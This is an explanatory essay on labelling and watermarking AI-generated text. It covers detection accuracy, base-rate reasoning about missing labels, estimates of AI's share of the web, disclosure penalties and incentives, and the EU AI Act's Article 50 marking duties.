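Theoretical and experimental results differ on how easily a watermark can be removed. Puccetti reports that Zhang and colleagues proved in 2024 that, under assumptions that looked reasonable, an attacker can always remove a watermark without spoiling the text. In 2025 Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the attack and found that watermarks can resist it in practice. The proof may still matter in the long run, but it doesn't show that today's watermarks are worthless against ordinary editing.

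Combining a watermark with a credential helps, and Puccetti recommends both for general-purpose chatbots. A reader with the original file can rely on the signature, and one with only the copied words can use the watermark. But the second reader still faces the problem of the altered date, because the copied words no longer carry the credential.

HTML's tags are public, so any crawler can read an `h1`. But most watermarks depend on a key the company must keep secret, because publishing it would help others imitate the mark as well as check it. Some researchers have built watermarks with a signature anyone can verify, but the systems Google and Anthropic use rely on secret keys.

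Each company's key also works only for its own models, so a negative result from Anthropic's detector doesn't rule out that Gemini wrote the text. Puccetti proposes a central service that would look for signed metadata first and then pass the text to every participating company's detector. Readers wouldn't have to guess which company to ask, but there would be more false alarms. If ten detectors each flagged 1% of human texts, and their errors were independent, nearly 10% of human texts would trigger at least one of them. The service could require stronger evidence from each detector, but it would then miss more short AI-generated texts.

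## What a reader can conclude from a label, and from its absence

Some AI-generated texts will reach readers without a label, whatever form the labels take. A crawler that finds no `h1` just looks for the headline elsewhere, but readers who see no AI label may conclude that a person wrote the text.

The closest precedents for drawing a conclusion from a missing label are P3P, where leaving out a code amounted to denying a practice, and `nofollow`, where Google treated an unlabelled link as a sincere recommendation. In both cases, people with something to hide benefited from leaving the label out.

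### A worked example

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 texts, AI wrote half, 40% of the AI texts carry a label, and 1% of the human texts carry one by mistake.

| | Labelled | Unlabelled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Human | 5 | 495 | 500 |
| Total | 205 | 795 | 1,000 |

A labelled text is AI-generated with probability 200/205, or 98%. An unlabelled one is AI-generated with probability 300/795, or 38%. The probability for any text in this collection is 50% before checking for a label, so a missing label lowers it by only 12 points. If the labelling rate rises to 90%, just 50 AI texts remain among 545 unlabelled ones, and the probability that an unlabelled text is AI-generated falls to 9%. The probability for labelled texts rises only from 98% to 99%.

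In general, if *b* is the share of texts that AI wrote, *r* the labelling rate and *f* the share of human texts with a mistaken label:

```
P(AI | no label) = b(1 − r) / [ b(1 − r) + (1 − b)(1 − f) ]
```

The strength of a label as evidence depends mostly on how *r*, the share of AI texts that are labelled, compares with *f*, the share of human texts labelled by mistake. If *r* is 40% and *f* is 1%, AI texts are forty times as likely as human ones to have a label, so a label is strong evidence even though most AI texts have none. That evidence becomes much weaker only if *r* is very low. If *r* were 4%, there would be four labelled AI texts for every mislabelled human one, and the share of labelled texts that are AI-generated would drop from 98% to 80%.

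Filtering out labelled text is therefore useful even when most AI text has no label. A company that collects web pages to train a language model, and wants less AI text in the collection, can discard everything with a label. In the example, this removes 200 of the 500 AI texts and 5 of the 500 human texts, which lowers the AI-generated share of the collection from 50% to 38%.

A missing label is not enough to certify a text as human. A writing contest that accepted every unlabelled entry as human would let in 300 AI texts. To be 95% sure that an unlabelled entry is human, the organisers would need about 95% of AI texts to be labelled, and to be 99% sure they would need about 99%. These figures are optimistic because the formula assumes that labels go missing at random. Entrants who want to cheat will strip the label or pick a model that doesn't add one, so the labelling rate among them could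 be close to zero even if it is 90% across the web.

With a watermark, the effective labelling rate also depends on the text's length. The checker for the one-round watermark described earlier detects nine in ten marked 200-word texts but only about a quarter of 50-word ones. If every AI text carried that watermark and the reader had the right key, a 200-word text with no detectable mark would have a 9% chance of being AI-generated, and a 50-word one would have a 43% chance. *Watermarking* (2026) describes a test that sets separate limits on the chances of wrongly attributing a watermark to a text and of wrongly ruling one out. A checker that respected both limits would presumably have to return "can't tell" for many short texts, which is less satisfying than "no mark found" but also less misleading.

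### How much of the web AI writes

Estimates can now replace the first invented figure, that AI wrote half of all texts. Four recent studies ran detectors, programs that infer AI authorship from style, on large samples of pages.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, from January 2019 to August 2026. It assumed that people wrote the pages from before 2022, used those pages to measure each detector's false-alarm rate, and corrected the later figures for false alarms and misses. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, took 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 crawls and counted the flagged pages without correcting for detector errors. It also looked separately at pages with a publication date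 after ChatGPT's release.

The other two studies covered only new material. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, selected English-language sites from the Internet Archive by the date the archive first saved them, and tested the longest paragraph on each page. For *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, the marketing agency Graphite ran three commercial detectors on 55,400 English articles and counted an article as AI-generated if the detectors classified it as mostly AI-generated.

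| What the study counted | AI share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All crawlable pages, August 2026 | 24% | Visokay and colleagues |
| English-only pages, August 2026 | 33% | Visokay and colleagues |
| English pages, July 2026 | 10% | Bestvater and colleagues |
| English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% | Bestvater and colleagues |
| New English sites, mid-2025 | 35% | Dolezal and colleagues |
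| New English articles, early 2026 | 50% | Graphite |

Much of the spread arises because some estimates cover new pages and others cover all pages. The web is full of old text, so the share for the whole web can keep climbing for years after the share for new articles levels off. That may be why Graphite finds a plateau since early 2025 while Visokay and colleagues find growth speeding up, from 4.6 percentage points a year to 8.1. Graphite's figure is probably too high for new text in general, because it samples only pages with schema.org article markup, which publishers who care about search traffic are more likely to use.

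The gap between 10% and 33% for English pages is harder to explain, since both studies used the same open detector. If it catches 72% of AI text, as Visokay and colleagues found on one benchmark, correcting for misses would raise the Pew figure only to about 14%. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text, and the two teams used different thresholds for flagging a page. These differences may explain the rest of the gap, but finding out would require running both methods on the same pages.

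So "half" is about right for new English articles but about double the share for the web as a whole. With 24% in the formula and the other invented figures unchanged, an unlabelled page has a 16% probability of being AI-generated. The AI share also varies widely between sites. Visokay and colleagues put it at 29.5% for .com pages and 5.8% for .gov pages. The probability for an unlabelled page is then 20% on .com and 4% on .gov, so a reader learns more from the web address than from the missing label.

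Most of the AI text in the August 2026 crawl dates from before the EU's marking duty, and apart from Gemini's output, little of it is likely to have a watermark. This older text will stay online unmarked even if every company marks all its output from now on. A trustworthy date before November 2022 is much better evidence of human authorship than a missing label, and the studies above rely on such dates to measure their detectors' false alarms.

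### How often AI text carries a label

The most direct count of how often AI-generated text is declared covers newspapers. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that a detector flagged about 9% of 186,000 articles as partly or fully AI-generated. 1,500 US newspapers had published the articles online in the summer of 2025. A manual check of 200 flagged articles found that 96.5% of the authors and 94% of the publishers had not disclosed any use of AI.

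The audit covered only visible labels and predates the EU duty. Some of the 200 may also have been false alarms with nothing to disclose. Still, a labelling rate of around 5% is far below the 40% in the example. At the reported rate of 3.5%, and if no human article was mislabelled, a missing disclosure would lower the probability that an article was AI-generated from 9% to 8.7%.

Watermarks should have raised the rate since August 2026, but outsiders can't measure by how much. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) point out that no public tool can test the systems companies run, so they tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models instead. Detection was close to chance on code, so a reader can conclude almost nothing about who wrote a piece of code from a missing watermark.

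Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tested from the outside whether Claude's text has a watermark. In the test, a model had to write a sentence containing a forty-digit number and ending with a random pick from four fruits. With this kind of watermark, the preceding words bias each choice, so certain numbers should make certain fruits more likely, however the sentence begins.

In September, Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic listed as marked, showed a big tilt. The average share of its favourite fruit varied by 57 percentage points from one number to another, against 7 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 12 for Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic did not yet list as marked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused more often for some numbers than for others. This broke a condition Desyatirikov had set in advance, so the verdict under the plan was "inconclusive".

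Desyatirikov repeated the test in November, when Anthropic's list included all three models. Sonnet 5's range had risen to 47 points and its pattern closely matched Fable's, while Haiku 4.5's range was still 13. The change in Sonnet 5 is the best outside evidence that Anthropic's marks are real, because the prompts were identical and the model refused none of them. However, an open model without any watermark produced a range of 59 points under similar conditions, which weakens the test. Even a clean result would have shown only that a company marks its output, not what share of AI text on the web has a readable mark.

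Better audits exist for images and video, where the file can contain a label that a platform can read and display as a notice. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025), by Rijsbosch and colleagues, examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate watermarking in 38% of them and adequate labelling of deepfakes in 8%. Both figures are shares of generators, not images, so a single popular generator could make the share of marked images much higher or lower.

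In 2025, Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, posted 516 AI images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that when the test was repeated in 2026, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of the posts and Instagram labelled 15 of 105, about 14%.

For *Drowning in AI Slop*, the latest of these audits, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) uploaded the output of ten AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labelled 61% of the uploads that carried standard provenance signals, and 33% of the deepfakes that experts had identified among ordinary posts on sensitive subjects. The team also found that platforms commonly strip the signals from a file after upload, so an image that someone downloads and reposts elsewhere may appear without a label.

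The invented 40% is therefore a plausible rate for images on social media. It is harder to apply to text, because copied words lose any file metadata and few platforms look for a watermark in a post. Most readers can't check a text for a watermark themselves, so for them a watermark's labelling rate is zero. Detection tools are patchy even for images. In *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, Indicator reported in August 2026 that seven of thirteen AI companies appeared to have no public detector, and that only one of the others' detectors recognised all of its own company's images.

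### What people infer when some items have labels

Readers don't do this arithmetic, and experiments suggest they read too much into a missing label. In the best-known experiment, Pennycook and colleagues (2020) showed 5,271 online participants a mix of true and false headlines. One group saw fact-checking warnings on some of the false headlines, and a control group saw none. The warnings modestly lowered belief in the headlines that had them. But the warning group also rated the headlines without warnings as more accurate than the control group did, apparently because they assumed somebody had checked those too. Pennycook and colleagues called this the implied truth effect. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

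A warning marks a claim as doubtful, whereas an AI label describes only how the content was made, so the effect need not carry over to labels, though it seems to for images. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises a study in which AI labels reduced belief in false claims that came with generated images, as intended. But participants also became more receptive to false claims that came with human-made images, and more sceptical of true claims that came with labelled ones. They evidently inferred, correctly, that unlabelled images were human-made, and then that the claims with those images were true, which didn't follow.

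The evidence for text is thinner. In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, which the paper on face evaluation also describes, people read identical human-written Airbnb profiles presented as written by a person or by AI. The AI attribution lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of both, which is what partial labelling creates. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) has a stronger sample, representative of UK adults, and found the effect stated in its title. But half the participants saw a labelled text and the other half an unlabelled one, so the design can't show how a label affects the text beside it.

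Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels*, argue that visible labels encourage "misplaced trust in unmarked content" and that people could exploit this by presenting unmarked AI text as human. The experiments make the misplaced trust plausible but don't settle how large the effect would be. A study could measure it by showing readers the same set of articles with labels on none, 40% or 90% of the AI-written ones, and comparing how much they trust the unlabelled articles. Some extra trust would be justified, since the probability that an unlabelled article is AI-written falls from 50% to 38% in the worked example, but readers may behave as if it had fallen to nearly zero.

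In a second experiment, with 1,568 participants, Pennycook and colleagues put a "verified" mark on some true headlines, and the implied truth effect disappeared. Participants could now tell a headline that had passed a check from one that nobody had checked. Weekly's `ai-disclosure="none"` similarly separates "we used no AI" from "we said nothing". But any publisher can type `none`, whereas the "verified" mark came from fact-checkers.

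### Detectors that judge by style

When web authors left out semantic markup, programs such as Firefox's reader view guessed the structure of a page from class names and commas. Style-based detectors similarly guess whether unlabeled text is AI-generated. Some, like Pangram, are trained on large collections of human and AI text. Others, like Binoculars, use a pair of language models to score how predictable a text is. Stylistic clues do appear across large amounts of text. Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes are about twice as frequent on recent web pages as they were in 2023.

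Current detectors can be very accurate on easy cases. Graphite generated 6,000 articles with GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and the three commercial detectors it tested missed between 0.07% and 2% of them on average. They wrongly flagged 1.4% to 1.8% of articles from before ChatGPT. Visokay and colleagues ran a newer commercial detector, Pangram 4, on 20,100 pages from before 2022, and it flagged two.

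The open detector that produced most of their estimate did much worse. They had set it to flag 1% of human text on benchmarks, but it flagged 4.5% of real English-only pages from before 2022 and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The false alarms clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates triggered them. The detector also missed 28% of AI texts on an English benchmark and 64% on a multilingual one, though both benchmarks mostly contain output from 2023 models.

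The choice of detector therefore matters a great deal for an unlabelled text, which in the worked example starts with a 38% chance of being AI-generated:

| Detector | Wrongly flags | Misses | AI probability after a flag | After no flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, English pages | 4.5% | 28% | 91% | 15% |
| Commercial, Graphite's test of Pangram | 1.8% | 1.4% | 97% | 1% |

With the commercial detector's rates, a clean result is much stronger evidence that a person wrote a text than a missing label is. That weakens the pessimistic case, which assumed that software would have little else to go on. But the calculation assumes that unlabelled AI texts are as easy to detect as the rest, and they are probably harder, because someone who removes a label may also rewrite the text. Graphite did not test drafts that a person had edited. On a set of essays that people wrote together with AI, one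 of Visokay and colleagues' two detectors flagged 94% and the other 34%. The typical essay was about three-quarters AI by word count, so the detectors differ in what they count as AI text as well as in accuracy.

Detectors also disagree about individual pages more than their overall agreement rate suggests. Pew Research Center's methodology reports that the open and commercial versions of Pangram agreed on 96% of pages. But most pages are human-written, so two programs that flagged pages at random, at the same rates as these two, would have agreed on about 90%.

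How much a detector's flag tells a reader depends, as with a label, on how common AI text is. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) imagines a detector that is right 95% of the time on both human and AI essays. If half the essays come from AI, a flagged essay has a 95% probability of being AI-generated. If only 1% do, the probability is 16%. Schnell also cites a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of English essays by non-native speakers. The experiment did not test today's detectors, but it shows that errors can affect some writers much more than others, which an average rate like Graphite's would hide.

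A wrong guess about authorship is harder to undo than a mistake in reader view, which a reader can close if it shows a cookie notice instead of the story. In October 2026, days after the Caine Prize for African Writing announced its winner, a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of the winning story as AI-generated. Visokay and colleagues, who describe the case, note that the prize put the story under review and that the author denies using AI.

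## Who gains and who loses from an AI label

Adding an `h1` to the bridge article takes the developer a few seconds, and no reader thinks less of a story because its headline has the right tag. Authors who skipped semantic markup were saving effort, but those who skip an AI label may also be protecting themselves, because the label can drive away a writer's readers or an AI company's customers, or lower a student's marks.

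### What disclosure does to trust

The largest penalties appear in experiments on trust in the person who discloses. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) gives three of the results. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' ads disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Softer wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread the work, did not remove the loss. *The transparency dilemma*, the paper on these experiments, reports that trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory.

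Penalties for the text itself are smaller. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Justin Berg, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans, covers 16 experiments in which 27,491 people evaluated creative writing. Ratings fell by 6.2% on average when participants learned that AI was involved, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. Berg's team tried presenting the AI as more human and framing the work as a collaboration, but nothing reliably reduced the penalty.

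*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* reports a similar result for news in a representative British sample of 3,861 people. Participants read an article about universal basic income, and for half of them the page ended with a line attributing the report to ChatGPT. That line lowered ratings of the article's accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and interest in the policy by 0.10 points on a four-point scale. Support for the policy did not change.

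The most useful studies for a writer deciding whether to disclose AI use vary the real author and the stated author separately. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) did this with written advice and 500 participants, who rated a language model's advice 0.59 points higher than people's advice, whatever the label. They also rated advice labelled as human 0.31 points higher than advice labelled as AI. If the two effects simply add up, an adviser who uses AI keeps the full 0.59-point gain by calling the advice human, but only about half of it by admitting the AI use.

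Some studies did not find a penalty for every label. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, 2026) tested news articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure and a detailed statement, and only the detailed statement lowered trust. But the study had 40 participants, too few to rule out a penalty as small as the British one. Both kinds of disclosure made readers more likely to check the sources, which is good for readers even if publishers would prefer that they trusted the article without checking. *Unspectacular Feed* also cites a study in which labels did not significantly change the engagement people reported.

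The penalty may also be shrinking. Berg's team collected its data in 2023 and 2024, and the British survey dates from mid-2024, when only 7% of the UK public used ChatGPT weekly. In that survey, the accuracy penalty was 0.16 points smaller among participants who had first read a short explanation of generative AI, a reduction as large as the average penalty. But Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell even among people who used AI often.

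### When hiding AI use pays

When nobody discloses AI use, LinkedIn posts with more AI writing tend to get more engagement. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, ran a detector on 995,629 LinkedIn posts by 420,288 authors. The detector scores each post from 0 to 1 for how heavily AI wrote or edited it. When a post scored 0.1 higher than the same author's other posts, it received 1.5% more reactions and comments. Authors who increased their use of AI over the study period gained 5.6% in engagement per post and posted 10.7% more often, while those who cut back lost 6.4% in engagement.

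These are correlations, and authors may use AI more on posts they care about. Most of the advantage came from the posts being longer and having fewer links. Once the team accounted for such features, the AI score no longer predicted total engagement, so readers seem neither to reward nor to punish AI style itself. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) likewise found no default penalty for unlabeled posts that authors had refined with AI. The penalty seems to arise when readers know that AI was used. Wu, Ng and colleagues cite research finding that labels on AI-generated content reduced engagement on TikTok.

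The main argument for disclosing anyway is that somebody else may reveal the AI use. Schilke and Reimann found that trust falls further when a third party exposes a writer than when the writer admits it. Suppose, for illustration, that trust falls 16 points after disclosure and 25 after exposure. Hiding the AI use then loses less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 16/25, or 64%. A writer who is unlikely to be checked will therefore hide it, which fits the audit of American newspapers in which about 95% of flagged articles disclosed nothing. A watermark raises the chance of exposure if journalists and fact-checkers can test for it. Once that chance passes 64%, the publisher loses less trust by labeling the text itself.

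Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, worked out what this choice means for a platform such as YouTube, which takes a share of what its creators earn. In their model:

1. A creator decides whether to use AI, which costs less but may produce better or worse content.
2. A creator who uses AI either labels the content, and viewers discount it, or hides the fact.
3. The platform's detector catches some of those who hide it. They pay a penalty and lose viewers' trust.

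Requiring creators to disclose AI use raises the platform's profit only when AI content is fairly good and saves a fair amount of money. If the content is poor, the rule mostly discourages people from using AI. If it is very good, the labels drive viewers away from content they would have enjoyed. Creators as a group lose in every case. As AI improves, the platform's best policy moves from strict enforcement to partial checks and then to no checks. These results come from a model that assumes viewers will keep discounting labelled content. If familiarity removes that penalty, creators would have less reason to hide AI use.

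### Why OpenAI held back its watermark

AI companies face a similar choice, but with customers instead of readers. In August 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had a working text watermark and had not released it. The company had been discussing the project for two years, and the watermark had been ready for about a year, according to The Decoder (2024). Willison (2024) saw two surveys from April 2023 as the key to the story. In one, people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. In the other, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival did not. OpenAI would therefore lose customers by releasing a watermark that benefits the public.

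OpenAI gave other reasons in an update to its *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). It said it had put images and audio first because people widely consider them riskier. It also worried that a text watermark could stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language. The concern about stigma was reasonable whatever the company's commercial motives. CEPA, a policy think tank, cites a British Council estimate that English has about four second-language speakers for every native one.

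By 2026 the EU had weakened the commercial argument by imposing the duty on OpenAI's rivals as well. Search Engine Journal reported that Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed the part of the code of practice that covers marking. On 5 October OpenAI announced a text watermark in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, but called the technology early and limited. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that developers who build on OpenAI's models could opt in at once, and that ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, would mark their text in the EU within weeks. When set to flag 1% of other texts by mistake, the detector catches about 80% of marked passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words), but 17% after a quarter of the words are changed.

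ChatGPT users outside the EU can therefore still get unmarked text, while Anthropic marks Claude's text everywhere. Anthropic now bears the risk that OpenAI's survey measured. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* reports that many Claude users cancelled their subscriptions when they heard about the watermark, some because they feared others would credit the AI for their work. The article gives no count, so the cancellations may have been few.

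### Whether watermarks make writing worse

Other users objected to the watermark's effect on the prose. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) set the strictest standard, that a writing tool must not give up "an iota of clarity, coherence, meaning, quality" to hide clues about where a text came from. Other critics argued that a watermark makes text worse by definition because it influences the choice of words.

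*The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the press replies of two computer scientists who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code. Kalina Bontcheva of the University of Sheffield said quality suffers only in very short texts, and that the drafters had discussed a threshold with the major companies and set it at 200 tokens. Dino Pedreschi of the University of Pisa agreed.

The "by definition" argument fails against watermarks like SynthID-Text, which change only the source of randomness used to pick words. Ordinary random sampling sometimes picks the weaker word too. The argument does work against red/green watermarks, which raise the probability of certain words.

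Two doubts remain. First, DeepMind also described a version of SynthID-Text that distorts the model's choices in exchange for a stronger signal, and outsiders cannot easily tell which version a company runs. Second, even the version without this distortion preserves words' original probabilities only on average over all possible keys, whereas a company uses one key for many texts. If the watermark caused the pattern that Desyatirikov measured in Claude's picks of fruit, people who give the model the same words will get the same picks more often than they should. No single reader would notice, but a thousand users asking for the same slogan might get less variety. A fair test of Daring Fireball's standard would give professional editors pairs of marked and unmarked texts in specialised fields.

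### Which machines act on AI labels for text

Publishers adopted schema.org because search engines rewarded them for it, but hardly any automated readers reward publishers for putting an AI label on text.

| Automated reader | What it acts on for text |
|---|---|
| Google Search | Quality and spam signals, whoever or whatever wrote the page |
| Google Merchant Center | A declared label on AI-written product titles and descriptions |
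| Amazon's book store | A declaration that authors make to Amazon, which shoppers do not see |
| LinkedIn | Readers' reports, through a button it was testing in August 2026 |
| Substack | Pangram's style-based detector |
| Web archives | Nothing, though they preserve labels in a page's HTML |

Google told site owners in February 2023 that it rewards good content however they produce it, and that using automation mainly to manipulate rankings breaks its spam rules. In March 2024 it extended those rules to cover mass-produced pages, whether people or software write them. It suggests explaining the use of AI where readers might wonder how a page was made. The rules don't give a label any effect on ranking, so publishers can only guess whether one would help or hurt. Some will guess that it hurts, because since January 2025 Google has instructed the people who rate its search results to give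 the lowest rating to pages made almost entirely with AI and with little effort.

Axios reported the measures at LinkedIn and Substack, neither of which depends on the writer's honesty. The disclosure rules at Meta and YouTube that Wu, Zhang and Mehra describe apply to images, audio and video. Merchant Center, where shops list products on Google, is the clearest case of a machine reader that requires a label for text. Since 2024, shops have had to put AI-written titles and descriptions in separate fields and label them with the IPTC's term for AI-generated media.

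AI developers have their own reason to want labels, which would let them leave AI text out of their training data. Eden points out that training on such text can lead to model collapse, a gradual loss of quality and variety as models learn from other models' output. But developers have other ways to filter it out, including style detectors, publication dates and, for their own models' output, the watermark's secret key. They also train on AI text deliberately when it is good, as Egami and Hamasaki did on a small scale. Fewer than 1,000 domains use `digitalSourceType`, so a filter that relied on it would remove almost nothing. Buyers of publishers' archives could pay more for human writing, but that would reward sellers for leaving labels off.

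To encourage AI labels as it did structured data, a search engine would have to offer a different reward. A star rating under a search result attracts clicks, whereas the experiments suggest that an "AI-generated" notice in the same place would reduce them. Merchants already worry about worse consequences than lost clicks, and Practical Ecommerce warns that a system for detecting AI text could lead to censorship of that text.

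Google's treatment of paid links is a better model, because a paid-link label also lowers the value of what it marks. Google could promise that an honest AI label never affects ranking and penalise publishers it catches lying. It is unusually well placed to catch them because it has the key to Gemini's watermark, so it could flag a page that declares `none` but consists of Gemini's text. It could not do this for text from Claude or ChatGPT without a shared detector like the one Puccetti proposes. For now, the remaining option is for gatekeepers such as Merchant Center, Amazon and academic journals to require a label as a condition of entry.

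### Labels for human writing

If readers prefer human writing, publishers who can say that a person wrote the text would gain the most from a label, especially where suspicion is widespread. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examines Amazon reviews in which readers accuse books of being AI-generated. Any author can face this accusation because the store shows no reliable record of how a book was written. Writers like the winner of the Caine Prize could have used such a record.

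It is hard to word an honest claim that a text is human-written, because nearly every writer now uses software with some AI in it. The Scholarly Kitchen says that, on a strict view of AI use, writers could hardly deny using it "unless you are working on a manual typewriter". ProudlyHuman, a certification scheme for human writing, therefore ignores minimal uses. Weekly's `none` value does not, so an essay could earn the certificate and still break the attribute's rules if it were labelled `none`.

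The larger problem is that if a "human-written" label is worth having, people have a reason to fake it. In the earlier example of 1,000 texts, half of them by AI, suppose every human author adds the label. If nobody lies, the label is always right. If a tenth of the AI texts also carry it, a labelled text has a 91% chance (500/550) of being human-written. If half do, the chance is 67%, and if all do, it is 50%, the same as without the label.

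Readers can't do much to stop this. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), some writers saw a warning about AI detection before they wrote and others did not. Judges then compared pairs of texts, one from each group, and picked the warned writer's text as the human one in 54% of 1,999 comparisons. That is a small advantage for the writers who knew their text might be checked.

A certifier with a good detector could do better. With the error rates that Graphite measured for Pangram, a certifier facing 250 false claims would let through three or four of them and turn away nine of the 500 honest writers, so 99% of its certificates would be correct. If cheats rewrote their drafts until the detector caught only half of them, 80% would be correct, and the nine honest writers would still have no certificate. The certifier could also ask for drafts and version histories, which are harder to fake. That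 might be worth the trouble for a novel or a prize entry, but the local news site could not do it for every story.

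## Who is obliged to label, and who checks

Without outside pressure, most writers won't add a label that drives readers away, and the strongest pressure is legal. Lawmakers have rarely regulated HTML directly, and no regulator fines a site for using a `div` where the standard recommends an `h1`. But disability law requires many sites to work for blind visitors, and pages without proper headings and links often don't.

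### What accessibility law achieved

The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 requires businesses that serve the public to accommodate disabled customers, but it doesn't mention websites. In 2016 Guillermo Robles, who is blind, sued Domino's Pizza because he could not order from its website with a screen reader. A federal appeals court let the case proceed in 2019, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision. Plaintiffs now file thousands of similar suits a year, and most defendants settle. The EU's Accessibility Act has applied to online shops, banks, e-book sellers and several other services since 28 June 2025, though it exempts the smallest service businesses.

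The usual standard in both places is WCAG, the guidelines behind WebAIM's checker. The `div` version of the bridge article would fail them at least twice, because its menu doesn't work from the keyboard and only text size identifies its headings. WCAG covers only markup that disabled visitors depend on. It once required valid syntax as well, but W3C dropped that rule in 2023 because browsers already repair the errors.

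Measured compliance has barely changed. WebAIM's failure rate fell by only three points in the six years to February 2025, despite frequent American lawsuits. It was a point higher in February 2026, eight months after the European act took effect. These figures can't isolate the effect of either law. Many of WebAIM's million sites have no customers in the EU, and a site that repairs 40 of its 50 errors still counts as a failure. A fair test would compare shops that sell in the EU with similar shops that don't, before and after June 2025.

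The effect is probably weak partly because the law has to reach so many people. If plaintiffs filed 5,000 suits a year, each against a different site in WebAIM's million, they would reach one site in 200. The duty also falls on the site's owner, not on the company whose software produced the markup. In 2025 the FTC ordered one toolmaker, accessiBe, to pay $1 million for claiming that its software could make any website meet WCAG. But the FTC objected to the advertising and did not require site-building software in general to produce good markup.

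### The two duties in Article 50

The EU's AI Act puts its main labelling duty on toolmakers. Article 50 deals with AI-generated text in two places:

- Paragraph 2 requires a provider to mark its system's output in a form that software can read, and to make the output detectable as AI-generated. The method has to be effective, interoperable (able to work with other companies' tools), robust and reliable, "as far as this is technically feasible".
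- Paragraph 4 requires a deployer to tell readers when AI generated or altered a text that informs the public on matters of public interest. In practice this means a visible label.

The deployer's duty has a large exception. Text needs no label if it has been through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

Two documents explain Article 50 in more detail. Independent experts published the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) in June 2026, and the European Commission followed in July with its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

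The European Commission found the code adequate on 8 July, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, agreed the next day, according to Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Signatories can therefore demonstrate compliance by following the code. Other companies must show that their own methods are good enough, and the Commission warns that different national authorities will assess them individually.

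### What the code requires for text

The code distinguishes free-form text, a bare run of characters such as a chatbot's reply, from containerised text, which sits inside a file such as a PDF. For a provider that signs, the main rules are:

- Free-form text longer than 200 tokens needs a watermark. For shorter text the code considers watermarks too unreliable.
- That single layer is enough, because free-form text cannot carry metadata. Containerised text needs both signed metadata and a watermark.
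- The provider must make its best efforts to keep metadata marks that are already on material users feed into its system. Its terms must forbid users to strip them, and it may not sell tools for getting around marks.
- Detection must be free of charge, though small providers may charge very heavy users. The provider may limit its detector for free-form text to verified experts, such as journalists, researchers and regulators, until better methods exist.
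- Providers must make their watermark detectors interoperable by 2 February 2027.

The third rule protects metadata but not watermarks. If a user pastes Claude's text into another company's chatbot and asks for a rewrite, the second company has no duty to preserve Claude's watermark. The rewrite will carry only the second company's mark, if that company uses one.

Providers can meet the February deadline by agreeing on a standard way to query each other's detectors, running a shared detector, or adding a "signpost", a publicly readable mark that shows which detector to use. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), an earlier draft would have made a publicly readable watermark compulsory for images, audio and video. IPTC expects free detection to let outsiders build automatic checkers for images, which fact-checkers now upload by hand to each company's system. Signposts are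 harder to use for text, since they would have to survive copying in the words themselves or in invisible characters. A shared detector like the one Puccetti proposed therefore looks more practical for text.

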